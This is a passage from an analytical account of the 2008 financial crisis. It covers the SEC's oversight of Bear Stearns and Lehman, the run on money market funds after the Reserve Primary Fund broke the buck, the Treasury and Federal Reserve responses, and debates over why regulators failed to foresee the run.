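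The division was right that bank supervisors elsewhere had made the same assumption, but its own reply weakens the claim that nobody could have seen the problem coming. In that reply, the division says that Bear Stearns had told SEC staff it had lost significant committed secured loans, and that such loans were becoming scarcer for most investment banks during 2007. Those losses were a reason to stop assuming that secured funding would always be available, although they didn't show that it could vanish within days.

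It is hard to settle whether capital or cash was the problem because each affected the other. Lenders who refuse good collateral want to avoid getting caught up in a bankruptcy, which worries them less when the borrower has plenty of capital. Investors had been showing this worry in the bond market, where a ten-year bond that Bear Stearns had recently sold at 3.62 percentage points above the Treasury rate was trading at 4.60 points above it by March. The auditors concluded that the firm had enough capital to pass the SEC's test but too little to keep its lenders.

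Cox and his staff also disagreed about how much power they had. Cox said the program had no explicit statutory authority to make holding companies maintain liquidity or limit their borrowing. The division said it had always believed it could order a firm in the program to raise capital or shrink. If the division was right, a lack of legal authority doesn't explain why staff never asked Bear Stearns to do either. A law making supervision mandatory would have prevented firms from leaving the program, but staff would still have had to be willing to challenge a firm that was passing its tests.

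### Whether the 2004 rules caused the high leverage

Some critics go further and say the SEC's 2004 rule change caused the investment banks' heavy borrowing. Lee Pickard, who once ran the SEC's broker-dealer division, blamed the losses at Bear Stearns and other large firms on too little capital and a lack of limits on debt. The audit partly supports this view. According to the audit, before the change a broker-dealer had to satisfy one of two rules, one of which limited its debt to 15 times its capital. The new program had no such limit, and Bear Stearns' assets reached about 33 times its equity.

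The SEC division replied that the big firms' broker-dealers had been using the alternative to the 15-to-1 rule, available since 1975. That alternative required capital equal to 2 percent of a total made up mainly of what customers owed the firm. It restrained borrowing indirectly, through the capital a firm had to set aside for its own trading positions. In addition, the 15-to-1 limit applied to a broker-dealer, while the 33-to-1 ratio describes the whole group, whose borrowing no American regulator had limited before 2004.

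This is a strong reply to the claim that the SEC lifted a 15-to-1 limit and the firms then doubled their borrowing, but it doesn't show that the change had no effect. The firms joined partly because the new method treated their capital more favorably, so it may have let their broker-dealers support more borrowing with the same capital. A better test would compare the change in each firm's borrowing after it joined with the change at similar firms over the same period.

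A fairer criticism of the SEC is that it did not add a leverage limit when it had the chance. Bank regulators already had such limits, and the SEC knew that Bear Stearns was highly leveraged. In early 2006, SEC staff also believed the firm was still adjusting its balance sheet at the end of each quarter, which would make its published leverage lower than its usual leverage. But a limit would have helped only if it was hard to avoid, and American banks had kept conduits off their balance sheets partly to get around their own leverage test.

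### The Federal Reserve's new lending and Lehman's failure

In March 2008 the Federal Reserve also used its emergency power under section 13(3) to open the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, which made overnight loans to large dealers. This gave the dealers a backstop, without which the SEC's liquidity test had not made sense.

The SEC and the Federal Reserve corrected the test by developing new scenarios in which firms lost some of their secured funding within a short period. The SEC also pressed the four remaining firms to hold more cash and borrow for longer, but Lehman Brothers still failed six months later.

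| Date in 2008 | What happened at Lehman |
|---|---|
| August 26 | JPMorgan, its clearing bank, gets the parent company to guarantee the broker-dealer's debts and post collateral |
| September 4 | JPMorgan learns that Lehman expects to report a loss of about $4 billion |
| September 9 | The parent company extends its guarantee to JPMorgan to cover every Lehman business, including derivatives |
| September 12 | JPMorgan reportedly freezes $17 billion of Lehman's cash and securities |
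| September 13–14 | Dealers and hedge funds meet to replace their contracts with Lehman, but manage to replace relatively few |
| September 15 | Lehman's parent company files for bankruptcy |

Lehman's tri-party lenders were leaving in the same week. Most of the table comes from press reports that Duffie cites. The $17 billion is a claim by Lehman's creditors, who had an interest in blaming JPMorgan and recovering the money. JPMorgan was also Lehman's biggest derivatives counterparty, and its agreements let it hold Lehman's assets as security for what Lehman might owe it. If the creditors' figure is right, JPMorgan alone tied up slightly more of Lehman's assets than Bear Stearns lost from its reserve between Monday and Thursday of its last week.

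The Fed's facility could do little about this. It lent against securities, so it could not replace collateral that Lehman had already given to JPMorgan or absorb a $4 billion loss. A firm could borrow from the facility every night and still fail if its clients left or its clearing bank stopped processing payments.

### The end of the program

Lehman's bankruptcy in September 2008 gave hedge funds a new reason to leave their brokers. Some of Lehman's London clients could not reclaim their securities because Lehman had pledged them to other lenders. Morgan Stanley's prime brokerage business reportedly lost almost a third of its assets in a single week later that month. The client securities Morgan Stanley could pledge for its own borrowing fell from $832 billion in August to $294 billion in November. At one point, insuring $100 million of Morgan Stanley's debt against default for a year cost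 more than $10 million.

Merrill Lynch agreed to sell itself to Bank of America on the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy. On September 21, the Federal Reserve approved applications from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies. This put them under the Fed's supervision and gave them access to the discount window and other government support. Some hedge funds then told Morgan Stanley they would probably return. It is hard to say how much its new status influenced them, because a government rescue of the whole industry also looked likely by then.

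The conversions gave both firms a permanent supervisor with legal authority and a regular place to borrow. The firms still had to finance most of their trading in the markets, because federal rules stop a bank from using its deposits to fund a broker-dealer in the same group.

Cox ended the SEC program on September 26. By then it had no investment bank holding companies left to supervise, as SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC’s Requests For Additional Authority* notes. The SEC still oversaw Goldman Sachs' and Morgan Stanley's broker-dealers, and American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report* says the agency would get information about the rest of each group from the Federal Reserve.

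## Money market funds: the run of September 2008

When Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008, its debt made up about 1.2 percent of the assets of the Reserve Primary Fund, a $65 billion money market fund. That was enough to start a run on the fund within hours, and it soon spread to funds that held no Lehman debt. American money market funds then had $3.58 trillion of assets. Prime funds, which lend mostly to banks and companies, held $2.18 trillion of this, and funds that buy government or municipal debt held the rest.

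### Why a fixed price rewards the first to leave

An ordinary mutual fund redeems its shares at that day's value of the assets behind them. SEC rules let money market funds round the price to the nearest cent, so a fund with assets worth 99.6 cents a share still pays $1. If the value falls below 99.5 cents, the fund must lower its price, which is called breaking the buck, unless its sponsor (the firm that manages it) makes up the loss.

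Suppose a fund has 100 shares and $100 of assets, and its assets lose 40 cents in value. It can still pay $1 a share. After 20 shares have been redeemed at that price, $79.60 is left for the other 80, which is exactly 99.5 cents each. One more redemption at $1 breaks the buck, even though the assets haven't lost any more value.

Now suppose the fund loses 1.2 percent of its assets and keeps paying $1 because it hasn't yet recognized the loss. If investors redeem half the shares, the fund has $48.80 left for the other 50, or 97.6 cents each. Their loss has doubled, from 1.2 cents to 2.4. In general, if a fund loses a fraction L of its assets and a fraction f of its shares leave at $1, each remaining share is worth

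1 − L/(1 − f)

An investor who suspects a loss should therefore leave early, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model, but here that is true even if the fund doesn't have to sell assets at a bad price. If it does, the remaining investors lose more. A bank has its owners' capital to absorb the first losses, but a money market fund does not.

The SEC tried to prevent losses by restricting what the funds could buy. According to Kacperczyk and Schnabl, a fund could put no more than 5 percent of its assets into the debt of any one top-rated issuer. But a fund at that limit would break the buck if the issuer defaulted and its debt lost slightly more than a tenth of its value. Spreading money among issuers also gives little protection if they all get into trouble together. Kacperczyk and Schnabl cite a Moody's study which found that the financial industry had originated 91.4 percent of the assets in the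 15 largest institutional prime funds.

### Sponsors as an informal backstop

When a fund lost money, its sponsor usually made up the loss. Sponsors covered losses on three issues of commercial paper in 1989 and 1990, and 25 sponsors supported their funds when interest rates jumped in 1994. They had no legal duty to help, but a sponsor whose fund broke the buck could expect to lose its other clients too. McCabe quotes a standard guide to the money markets that called the arrangement "something akin to private insurance".

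Before 2008 only one money market fund had broken the buck, and the rest of the industry hardly noticed. The Community Bankers Mutual Fund, a small fund for institutions, had bought notes that lost value when interest rates rose in 1994, and its sponsor couldn't afford to cover the loss.

The run on ABCP in August 2007 was a much larger test. Sponsors supported at least 44 funds that held troubled paper, according to an SEC count that McCabe cites. No investor lost money. Over the next year, prime funds grew by $425 billion, or 24 percent, partly because other places to keep cash had performed badly.

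The sponsors' record of rescuing their funds probably made the funds more fragile. McCabe argues that it attracted very cautious investors who would not have bought the shares without expecting a rescue. No regulator checked whether a sponsor could afford one, and many sponsors were financial firms likely to be short of money in the same crisis as their funds.

### The Reserve Primary Fund

The founders of Reserve Management, the Primary Fund's sponsor, had created the first money market fund. One of them, Bruce Bent, used to criticize competitors for taking risks to raise their yields. Until September 2005, the Primary Fund stated in its filings that it did not invest in commercial paper.

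Commercial paper rose from 1 percent of the Reserve Primary Fund's assets in July 2007 to nearly 60 percent a year later, according to the Investment Company Institute's *Report of the Money Market Working Group* (2009). Much of the increase was asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP), which had become more profitable to hold because other investors were avoiding it. In the year before the August 2007 run, overnight ABCP paid an average of 0.03 percentage points more than banks charged each other for overnight loans, and this difference rose to 0.46 points in the year after.

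The fund's yield rose from the bottom fifth of institutional funds to the top tenth within two months. Its assets grew from $30 billion to $67 billion in a year, and institutions supplied 90 percent of the new money.

By November 30, 2007, the fund held $375 million of Lehman's commercial paper. In the fund's report for the six months ending that day, Bent complained about other firms' "foolhardy quest for a few extra basis points". By February 2008, the fund held $775 million of Lehman debt. After the government helped rescue Bear Stearns in March, the fund replaced maturing Lehman paper with new paper due in October, which brought the total to $785 million. The Investment Company Institute suggests that the rescue had convinced some investors that the government wouldn't let a major investment bank fail.

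The institute also says it understands that many funds tried to get rid of their Lehman paper after Bear Stearns collapsed. The institute is the funds' trade association, so it had a reason to portray Reserve as an exception. In McCabe's sample, 12 percent of prime funds still held Lehman debt when Lehman failed.

By 8:40 on the morning of the bankruptcy, the Primary Fund's investors had asked to withdraw more than $5 billion, according to a federal judge's opinion in later litigation, Gardephe (2009). At 10:10, State Street, the bank that held the fund's assets, stopped paying out redemptions. By 10:30, the requests had doubled. By the end of the day they came to almost $25 billion, of which investors had received $10.7 billion.

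Whether the fund had already broken the buck on Monday depended on the value of its Lehman debt. At 4 p.m. the fund valued the debt at 80 cents on the dollar. This implied a loss of $157 million, or about a quarter of 1 percent of the fund's assets, which was small enough that the fund could still round its share price to $1. Massachusetts regulators later said in a complaint that market prices were roughly 45 to 80 cents. At 45 cents, the loss would have been about two-thirds of 1 percent, enough to break the buck. On Tuesday morning, an error in Reserve's accounting spreadsheet reset the debt to full value, and nobody discovered the error until November.

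At 4 p.m. on Tuesday, September 16, the fund valued the Lehman debt at zero and announced a share price of 97 cents. Losing all of a 1.2 percent holding would normally leave 98.8 cents a share. The price was lower, probably because Reserve had said it would pay $1 a share to everyone who asked before 3 p.m. Kacperczyk and Schnabl report that the fund had paid out $10.8 billion and faced about $28 billion of further requests. If all those investors got their full dollar, the remaining assets of about $26 billion would have to bear the $785 million loss, a drop of 3 cents a share.

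Redemption requests eventually reached about $60 billion, nearly the whole fund. The SEC allowed the fund to suspend redemptions from September 17, and two years later the fund still hadn't paid out all its assets. Other sponsors covered their funds' losses on Lehman debt, but Reserve Management didn't have the money. In 2009 the SEC accused the company of falsely claiming that it would support the fund. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC accuses Reserve Management, top execs of fraud* reported that the company said it would defend itself vigorously.

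### How much money left

Investors had started pulling money out of other prime funds on Monday, and they withdrew much more after Reserve announced the 97-cent price. Published totals for the run differ because they cover different funds and different dates.

| Source | Funds covered | Period | Net withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kacperczyk and Schnabl | The whole sector, or institutional investors in it | About a week | $172 billion |
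| Investment Company Institute | Prime funds, without Reserve's | September 12–19 | About $300 billion |
| McCabe | Prime funds | Four weeks from September 10 | $450 billion |

The first two totals differ mainly because many investors moved their money from prime funds to Treasury-only funds, which reduced the assets of prime funds but left the sector's total unchanged. If both totals covered the same week, about $128 billion of the $300 billion would have stayed in money market funds. The match can't be exact, because Kacperczyk and Schnabl don't give precise dates. They also describe their figure once as withdrawals from the whole sector and once as withdrawals by institutional investors. McCabe's total is higher mainly because it covers four weeks.

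The $300 billion is a better measure of the damage, because banks and companies lost that funding even when the money stayed in the sector. Prime funds had to raise cash by selling commercial paper, but the dealers who normally bought it were also short of cash. Reserve may have made things worse on Tuesday by offering its entire portfolio for sale. The Investment Company Institute believes some dealers treated the prices on Reserve's list as the most they should pay for similar paper.

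The run also reached funds without bad assets. The Putnam Prime Money Market Fund had no Lehman debt, but a few institutions owned much of the fund and were withdrawing heavily. Putnam closed it on September 18 to avoid selling into a falling market. Six days later, Putnam merged it into a fund run by its competitor Federated, at $1 a share. American Beacon's Money Market Select Fund, which also had no Lehman debt, paid large withdrawals partly in securities.

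Over the four weeks McCabe studied, institutional prime funds lost $410 billion, or 30 percent of their assets, while funds for individual savers lost $40 billion, or 5 percent.

### Which funds lost the most

McCabe compared withdrawals from 116 institutional and 135 retail prime funds between September 9 and October 7, 2008. Ten of the institutional funds lost more than half their assets, while 20 took in more money than they paid out. He tested whether information available before the run, grouped into three kinds of risk, could have predicted these differences.

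**Portfolio risk** is the chance that a fund's assets will lose value. McCabe measured it mainly by the fund's yield before fees over the previous year, since riskier debt usually pays more. Among institutional funds, a yield 0.14 percentage points higher was associated with withdrawals about 9 percentage points larger. Whether a fund had a top credit rating made no significant difference.

Holding Lehman debt predicted larger withdrawals in the week ending September 16, but in the following week funds with Lehman debt had smaller withdrawals than similar funds without it. McCabe suggests that investors calmed down when sponsors such as Bank of New York Mellon announced that they would cover the losses. Over the whole four weeks, holding Lehman debt did not predict larger withdrawals.

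**Investor risk** is the chance that a fund's shareholders will leave suddenly. Withdrawals were larger from institutional funds with low fees, which tend to attract sophisticated investors. They were also larger from funds whose flows had varied a lot during the previous year or had closely followed changes in yield. These three measures account for almost all of the 21-point gap in average flows between institutional and retail funds. McCabe treats this calculation as only illustrative, because institutions also reacted more strongly than individuals to the same risks.

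**Sponsor risk** is the chance that a fund's sponsor won't be able to help the fund. McCabe measured it by the cost in early September of insuring the sponsor's debt against default, and found that institutional funds with riskier sponsors had larger withdrawals. This evidence is more limited, because he had this cost for only 50 institutional funds.

Larger funds also lost a bigger share of their assets, and twelve of them accounted for more than half of all withdrawals from institutional funds. The reason is less clear, because large funds had lower fees, were more likely to hold Lehman debt, and would have needed more money from a sponsor in a rescue.

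McCabe concludes that the run was selective. This convincingly describes which funds suffered most, but it doesn't show that investors were reacting only to bad assets. They may also have left sound funds like Putnam's because they expected others to leave. The measures of investor risk may reflect this fear, or they may identify people who move their money at the first sign of trouble. Data on total withdrawals from each fund can't distinguish between these explanations.

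In August 2007, withdrawals were mostly unrelated to the same kinds of risk measures. Half of the prime funds in McCabe's sample, 124 of 249, held ABCP that led to a rescue of at least one fund. Yet prime funds lost only about $14 billion to withdrawals in three weeks, or 0.8 percent of their assets. There were exceptions, such as a large Credit Suisse fund that reportedly lost more than half its assets. But most investors evidently expected sponsors to pay for any losses, as the sponsors did.

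In 2007, funds that had taken more risk were more likely to need support from their sponsors. A fund whose yield was 0.03 percentage points higher in the year before the crisis was 13 percentage points more likely to need support. Funds affiliated with banks were 26 to 41 percentage points more likely to hold troubled asset-backed commercial paper. Their managers may have taken more risk because they expected the bank to pay for losses, though McCabe notes that they may simply have been more familiar with complicated securities.

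### The government guarantee

On Friday, September 19, the Treasury announced that it would guarantee money market funds. It had no fund set aside for this and didn't expect Congress to act in time. *Temporary Guarantee Program for Money Market Funds* (McNamara 2016) explains that the Treasury instead used the Exchange Stabilization Fund, a reserve of about $50 billion that Congress had created in 1934 to help manage exchange rates.

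The guarantee worked as follows:

1. A fund could join if its assets were worth at least 99.5 cents a share on September 19. This kept the Treasury from paying for losses that had already happened.
2. The fund paid 0.01 percent of the covered amount for the first three months, or 0.015 percent if its assets were worth less than 99.75 cents a share. On $10 billion, the lower fee was $1 million.
3. If the fund later fell below 99.5 cents and its sponsor didn't restore the value, it had to sell its assets and give the proceeds to investors.
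4. The Treasury then paid whatever investors still needed to get $1 a share. If a $100 million fund raised only $90 million, the Treasury would pay $10 million.

McNamara calls this "death insurance", because a fund had to close before its investors could claim. The Treasury wanted sponsors to keep rescuing their funds, and the threat of closure gave them a strong reason to.

At first the Treasury planned to cover any shares an investor held when a fund broke the buck, including shares bought after the announcement. The FDIC objected that people with uninsured bank deposits might then move their money into the funds and start a run on the banks. The Treasury agreed to cover only shares that investors already owned on September 19. The Investment Company Institute also lobbied for this limit.

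Some funds resisted the plan at first, because the stronger ones didn't think they needed protection and many firms worried that permanent regulation would follow. The Treasury set the fees low enough to get nearly every fund to join, so that joining wouldn't look like weakness. 1,486 funds joined, with $3.2 trillion in assets, or 93 percent of the market. The Exchange Stabilization Fund could have paid for losses of less than 2 percent of that amount, though much of the money in the funds was in safe Treasury securities or had arrived too late to be covered.

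The Treasury collected about $1.2 billion in fees and never had to pay a claim, but fund sponsors and the Federal Reserve bore some of the risk. As many as a third of the 100 largest funds suffered losses that could have made them break the buck, and their sponsors paid each time. The Federal Reserve financed purchases of the funds' assets.

### The Federal Reserve's purchases

A guarantee reassures investors but doesn't give a fund the cash to pay them, so on the same Friday the Federal Reserve announced the Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility (AMLF). The Federal Reserve lent banks the money to buy high-quality asset-backed commercial paper from money market funds. If the paper defaulted, the bank could hand it over instead of repaying the loan, so the Federal Reserve bore the loss. Lending peaked at $152 billion on October 1.

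The worst withdrawals ended within days, but it is hard to tell whether the guarantee or the AMLF stopped them, since both began on the same day. McNamara cites researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, who found that the run had already eased on September 18 as people discussed a possible guarantee. There is also evidence that the AMLF helped. A study by Duygan-Bump and colleagues, which McCabe cites, found that funds with more ABCP lost more money early in the run but recovered quickly once the Federal Reserve announced the program.

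Neither program got the funds to resume their earlier lending. Kacperczyk and Schnabl show that within a month of Lehman's failure, the funds had cut commercial paper from 24.2 to 16.9 percent of their assets and bought more government debt. Banks and companies still couldn't sell enough new paper, and much of what they did sell was due within days. Total commercial paper outstanding fell from $1.76 trillion to $1.43 trillion in the month after the Primary Fund broke the buck.

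On October 7, the Federal Reserve announced the Commercial Paper Funding Facility (CPFF), which lent to these borrowers directly by buying their three-month paper. It charged a standard measure of short-term borrowing costs plus 2 percentage points for unsecured paper and 3 points for ABCP. The purchases started in late October, and borrowing costs soon fell. By early January 2009, the Federal Reserve's programs held $357 billion of commercial paper, or 22.4 percent of the market, making the Federal Reserve the largest single buyer.

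### Deposit insurance without the rules

Kacperczyk and Schnabl describe the Treasury guarantee as deposit insurance, and like deposit insurance, it removed investors' reason to rush to withdraw. But the FDIC had examined banks before insuring them in 1934 and pressed them to hold more capital. The Treasury had to decide which funds to cover in the middle of a run, and it accepted almost any fund that had not already broken the buck. Unlike the FDIC, it also set no limit per investor, so a company with $50 million in a fund on September 19 had all of it covered.

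The funds had paid nothing for this protection before they needed it. The Treasury let the guarantee expire on September 18, 2009, and investors' money in the funds was uninsured again.

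## Why the run was not prepared for

The Treasury and the Federal Reserve devised most of their help for money market funds, securities dealers and issuers of commercial paper after the runs had started. Yet uninsured short-term funding had been growing for three decades, and by 2007 it was comparable in size to the banking system. Some researchers think officials didn't see the danger, but a few officials had publicly described the change and judged it mostly safe. Other officials have said they lacked the legal power to act. Some economists think the gap in protection was secondary, because losses on housing would have caused a crisis anyway.

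### What the Federal Reserve's committee discussed

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets the Federal Reserve's interest rate, publishes transcripts of its meetings after five years. Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz used these transcripts in *Seeing Like the Fed* (2017) to study why officials were so slow to recognize the crisis. A working-paper version, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, covers meetings from 2000 to 2008 and combines close reading with a topic model. A topic model is a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear together and estimates each group's share of each document.

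The language of macroeconomics, the study of growth, inflation and employment, dominated the meetings throughout. The committee discussed housing, subprime mortgages and the securities built from them, but it treated each as a separate subject. Fligstein and colleagues also describe a habit they call "positive asymmetry". Members tended to interpret uncomfortable facts in reassuring ways, and they treated facts that didn't fit as minor or normal.

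A macroeconomic forecast could easily miss a run. Suppose house prices fall 10 percent. Homeowners feel poorer and spend less, and builders put up fewer houses. A forecaster can estimate both effects and predict a mild slowdown. That calculation leaves out a money market fund that stops lending to a dealer because the dealer holds bonds backed by those houses. In September 2007, the Fed's research director, David Stockton, told the committee that much of what had happened in financial markets "doesn't even directly feed into our models".

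According to the working paper, the committee showed surprisingly little recognition of a serious economic meltdown even after Lehman Brothers failed. It met the next day and left its interest rate unchanged. The transcripts show how slowly the committee understood what the run would do to the economy, but they are weaker evidence of who at the Federal Reserve understood the run itself, because the Board of Governors and the New York Fed handled emergency lending. By the day of that meeting, the Fed had been lending to securities dealers for six months, and that day the Board authorized a loan of up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG.

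Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015), in *What Were They Thinking?*, studied the same transcripts along with the Fed's public documents and concluded that the Fed was aware of the problems but largely unconcerned. Their summary on VoxEU describes a long discussion of housing at a June 2005 meeting. Some staff thought houses might be overvalued by as much as 20 percent, while others argued that rising home values had made mortgages safer. Cathy Minehan, the president of the Boston Fed, wondered whether new and untested credit derivatives could cause wider turmoil. Susan Bies, a member of the Board, said that some risky lending practices of the past were coming back. By the end of the second day she was no longer very worried, because banks had record profits and capital, which she thought gave them "a huge cushion."

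Golub and colleagues also found that from 2004 through 2006 the committee rarely mentioned collateralized debt obligations (bonds built from other bonds) or credit default swaps (insurance against a borrower's default). Their count is only a partial test, because both terms refer to assets or insurance on assets, and the run was on funding. Counting mentions of repo, commercial paper and money market funds would be more useful.

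The Fed's neglect of Long-Term Capital Management is more telling. The Fed arranged a private rescue of this heavily indebted hedge fund in 1998, and Board member Laurence Meyer told his colleagues at the time that they needed to study the episode. Between 1999 and 2006 the committee mentioned the fund twice, both times in passing. The fund appears in 12 of 14,253 public Fed documents from 1998 to 2008.

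Fligstein and colleagues blame macroeconomic theory for the committee's failure to connect events, whereas Golub and colleagues emphasize strategy and routine. Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed in these years, believed that bubbles were hard to identify and that popping one early could do harm. They preferred to limit the damage after a bubble burst, and the mild recession of 2001 made them more confident in this approach. But the crash before that recession was in technology stocks, which many people had bought with their own money, and it involved little borrowing or securitization.

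The meetings also discouraged argument. Each member spoke for about five minutes, and the committee wanted to agree on an interest rate. Staff from the division that supervised banks rarely attended, and members mentioned that division only eight times from 1996 through 2007. Bank supervisors had helped write the capital rules for the conduits' guarantees, so people elsewhere in the same institution probably had some of the information the committee needed.

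Committee members may also have kept unusual worries out of the transcripts. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2015) found that after the Fed became more open about its meetings in 1993, members spoke with more discipline but were also more inclined to conform, though the benefit of discipline was probably larger. Calomiris (2020) accuses Fed governors of orchestrating their recorded deliberations. The transcripts are therefore good evidence that the committee never worked through how housing losses could cause a run, but they can't establish that nobody there had thought of it.

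### Officials who saw the change and thought it was safe

Timothy Geithner, a member of the committee and president of the New York Fed, had already described the change in public, at a conference on financial crises on October 1, 2004. According to the text of his speech, *Changes in the Structure of the U.S. Financial System* (Geithner 2004), banks and other depository institutions held about a fifth of all assets at American financial institutions, less than half their share in 1984. Firms outside the full set of bank capital rules and supervision held most of the rest. He said several of these firms were so large that even an expected failure could seriously damage markets and other firms.

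He also knew where some of the pressure could build. He pointed out that two institutions cleared most trades in government securities and the related tri-party repo market, where more than $1 trillion changed hands twice a day. He added that new ways of transferring risk might move it to places with weaker supervision.

Still, Geithner concluded that "the positive aspects dominate". One reason was that nonbank firms had different risks from banks, so he expected that if one part of the system got into trouble, another could expand to take over its lending. Large banks also had more capital and more varied businesses than before. He thought shocks might spread faster, but that more firms would share the losses.

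This reasoning failed because the parts of the system depended on each other, so the run on the conduits in August 2007 also made banks less willing to lend. Spreading the losses among many firms also meant that lenders didn't know which firms had them.

Geithner added serious qualifications. He said that nobody knew much about how a crisis would develop in the new system, that a calm decade might have made it look safer than it was, and that manias and panics would probably return. He also wanted large firms outside banking to meet stricter standards. He expected the SEC's new program for investment banks to achieve some of this, though he said it wasn't clear how the program would work in practice. But he did not propose a regular lender of last resort for firms outside banking.

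Borio and White (2003) were more worried. Both worked at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. In *Whither Monetary and Financial Stability?*, which they presented at the Federal Reserve's annual meeting in Jackson Hole, they argued that controlling inflation did not guarantee a stable financial system. Central banks usually raise interest rates when inflation rises, so if inflation stays low, borrowing and asset prices can climb together for years without a response. Banks also look healthiest near the end of such a boom, when their collateral is worth the most. Borio and White recommended that central banks and regulators pay attention to this buildup before a crisis.

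Two years later, at the same meeting, Raghuram Rajan, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, asked whether modern finance had made the world riskier. Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, argues that fund managers gain more from success than they lose from failure, because investors move money into a fund that does well faster than they leave one that does badly. This encourages managers to take risks that investors can't see, especially risks of rare but large losses.

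Suppose a manager sells a guarantee that earns $1 million a year and has a 2 percent chance each year of costing $60 million. The expected loss is $1.2 million a year, so the guarantee is a bad deal. But the manager has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without a loss, and during that time he appears to earn extra money without extra risk. Rajan added that managers also copy each other's investments, since nobody looks worse than his rivals if they all lose together.

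Rajan came closest to describing what later happened when he discussed cash. In 1998, investors who abandoned commercial paper moved some of their money into banks. The banks then used credit lines agreed in advance to lend to companies that could no longer sell their paper. Rajan doubted that banks could do this again, because they now needed liquid markets themselves to hedge complicated products and honor guarantees. Investors might therefore distrust them in the next crisis. Investors came to distrust the banks that sponsored conduits in roughly this way in August 2007.

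He still thought the probability of a "catastrophic meltdown" was small, though higher than before. He thought regulators might need to supervise hedge funds as well as commercial and investment banks, and suggested that managers keep part of their pay in the investments they managed. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary who was in the audience, called the paper's premise largely misguided.

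Rajan had anticipated the argument that the system had survived several shocks. The 1987 crash and the fall in technology stocks had mainly hurt shareholders, and he said a shock to lending might be different. This was the best answer to the Fed's confidence after 2001, and officials could have considered it without knowing when the next crisis would come.

### The commercial paper run of 1970

There had also been an earlier run on uninsured short-term debt. In June 1970 the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt with commercial paper outstanding. According to the 2011 report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the later crisis, investors who held other companies' paper became worried and refused to renew it, and the market almost shut down.

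The Federal Reserve responded by lending banks almost $600 million so that they could lend to companies whose paper was coming due. It also suspended the interest-rate ceiling on some large short-term certificates of deposit, so banks could attract the money that was leaving commercial paper. After that, companies that issued paper usually arranged backup credit lines with banks, the practice that partly reassured Diamond and Dybvig in 1983.

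Given this history, people could probably have imagined a run outside the banking system, but the earlier episodes may also have made officials too comfortable. In both 1970 and 1998, the investors leaving commercial paper trusted the banks, so the Fed could help companies by helping banks. By 2007 banks had promised to support about $900 billion of asset-backed commercial paper alone. A run on commercial paper could now hurt banks through the backup lines adopted after 1970, among other ways.

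### Whether regulators had the power to act

Geithner, then Treasury secretary, gave a different explanation in his testimony to the commission, *Causes of the Financial Crisis and the Case for Reform* (Geithner 2010). He called the lack of legal authority over shadow banking a principal cause of the crisis. The Fed could not set capital requirements for investment banks, AIG or independent finance companies. No agency could limit the risks in markets that depended on money market funds, and none could stop business from moving to where the rules were lighter.

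Geithner was asking Congress for new powers at the time, so he had a reason to emphasize the gaps in regulators' authority. But the gaps were real, as the SEC's voluntary program for the investment banks had shown. Geithner also conceded that regulators had often not used their existing authority early or strongly enough.

The commission's majority went further and said that regulators had the power to protect the financial system but chose not to use it. Its main example was a 1994 law that let the Federal Reserve set standards for mortgage lending, including lending by companies that weren't banks. The Fed did not adopt broad rules under this law until July 2008, after most of the bad loans had been made.

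How much power was missing depended on where the run took place.

| Where investors ran | What regulators could already do | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Bank-sponsored conduits | Require banks to hold full capital against their guarantees | Little that mattered for this step |
| Money market funds | Restrict the debt that funds bought | Offer permanent insurance on their shares |
| Investment banks | Tighten the tests that firms had agreed to meet | Keep a firm in the SEC's program, or give it regular access to the Fed |
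| Tri-party repo | Supervise the two clearing banks | Set rules for all the lenders and borrowers together |

Lack of power is therefore a poor explanation for the first run, on the conduits, because American bank regulators had considered higher charges for the guarantees and settled on a low one in 2004. It only partly explains the run on money market funds. Geithner mentioned in the same testimony that the SEC had recently tightened its rules on the funds' holdings, which it did before Congress passed any reform. His argument was stronger for investment banks, although the SEC's staff had seen problems at Bear Stearns and done little about them.

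Regulators also needed political support, and attempts to extend the rules had often failed. Congress rejected Paul Volcker's 1981 request to make money market funds hold reserves. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the agency that regulates futures trading, proposed examining whether privately traded derivatives needed more regulation. The heads of the Treasury, the Fed and the SEC publicly opposed her, and in 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the financial industry spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying from 1999 through 2008.

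VoxEU's summary plays down the industry's influence at the Fed because there was no evidence of bribery or corruption. That is a weak test, because an official can come to see a business the way its managers do without taking money from them. In the dispute over derivatives, Born asked for a review and her most powerful opponents were other regulators, which suggests that opinion among officials mattered at least as much as the law.

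### The case that bad loans mattered more

If the crisis was mainly a matter of bad loans, a better backstop would have achieved much less. John Taylor, an economist at Stanford, makes one version of this argument in *The Financial Crisis and the Policy Responses* (2009). He blames the Fed for keeping interest rates too low after 2001, which encouraged the housing boom. His benchmark is a formula he had proposed in 1993:

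interest rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

All the figures are percentages, and the output gap is how far the economy is above or below its normal capacity. With inflation at 2 percent and output 2 percent below capacity, the formula gives an interest rate of 3 percent. The Fed kept its rate at 1 percent from June 2003 to June 2004. Taylor's simulations suggest that the housing boom would have been much smaller if the Fed had followed the formula. Bernanke replied in 2010 that the Fed's policy looks close to normal if the formula uses the inflation officials expected at the time. He also pointed out that low interest rates explained little of the difference in house price growth between countries.

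Taylor also thinks the Fed misread the trouble that began in August 2007, when banks started charging each other much more for three-month loans. The Fed treated this as a shortage of cash. In *A Black Swan in the Money Market* (2009), Taylor and John Williams tested that explanation by comparing the interest rates on unsecured loans and loans backed by safe collateral. A bank that is short of cash should charge more for both, while a bank that fears the borrower will fail should charge more only for the unsecured loan. The gap between the two rates moved closely with the stress in the market, so they concluded that banks feared each other's losses. In that case, lending banks more cash would not solve the problem, and they found little sign that the Fed's auctions of cash reduced the stress. McAndrews, Sarkar and Wang (2008) found that the auctions did help, using a different statistical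 approach.

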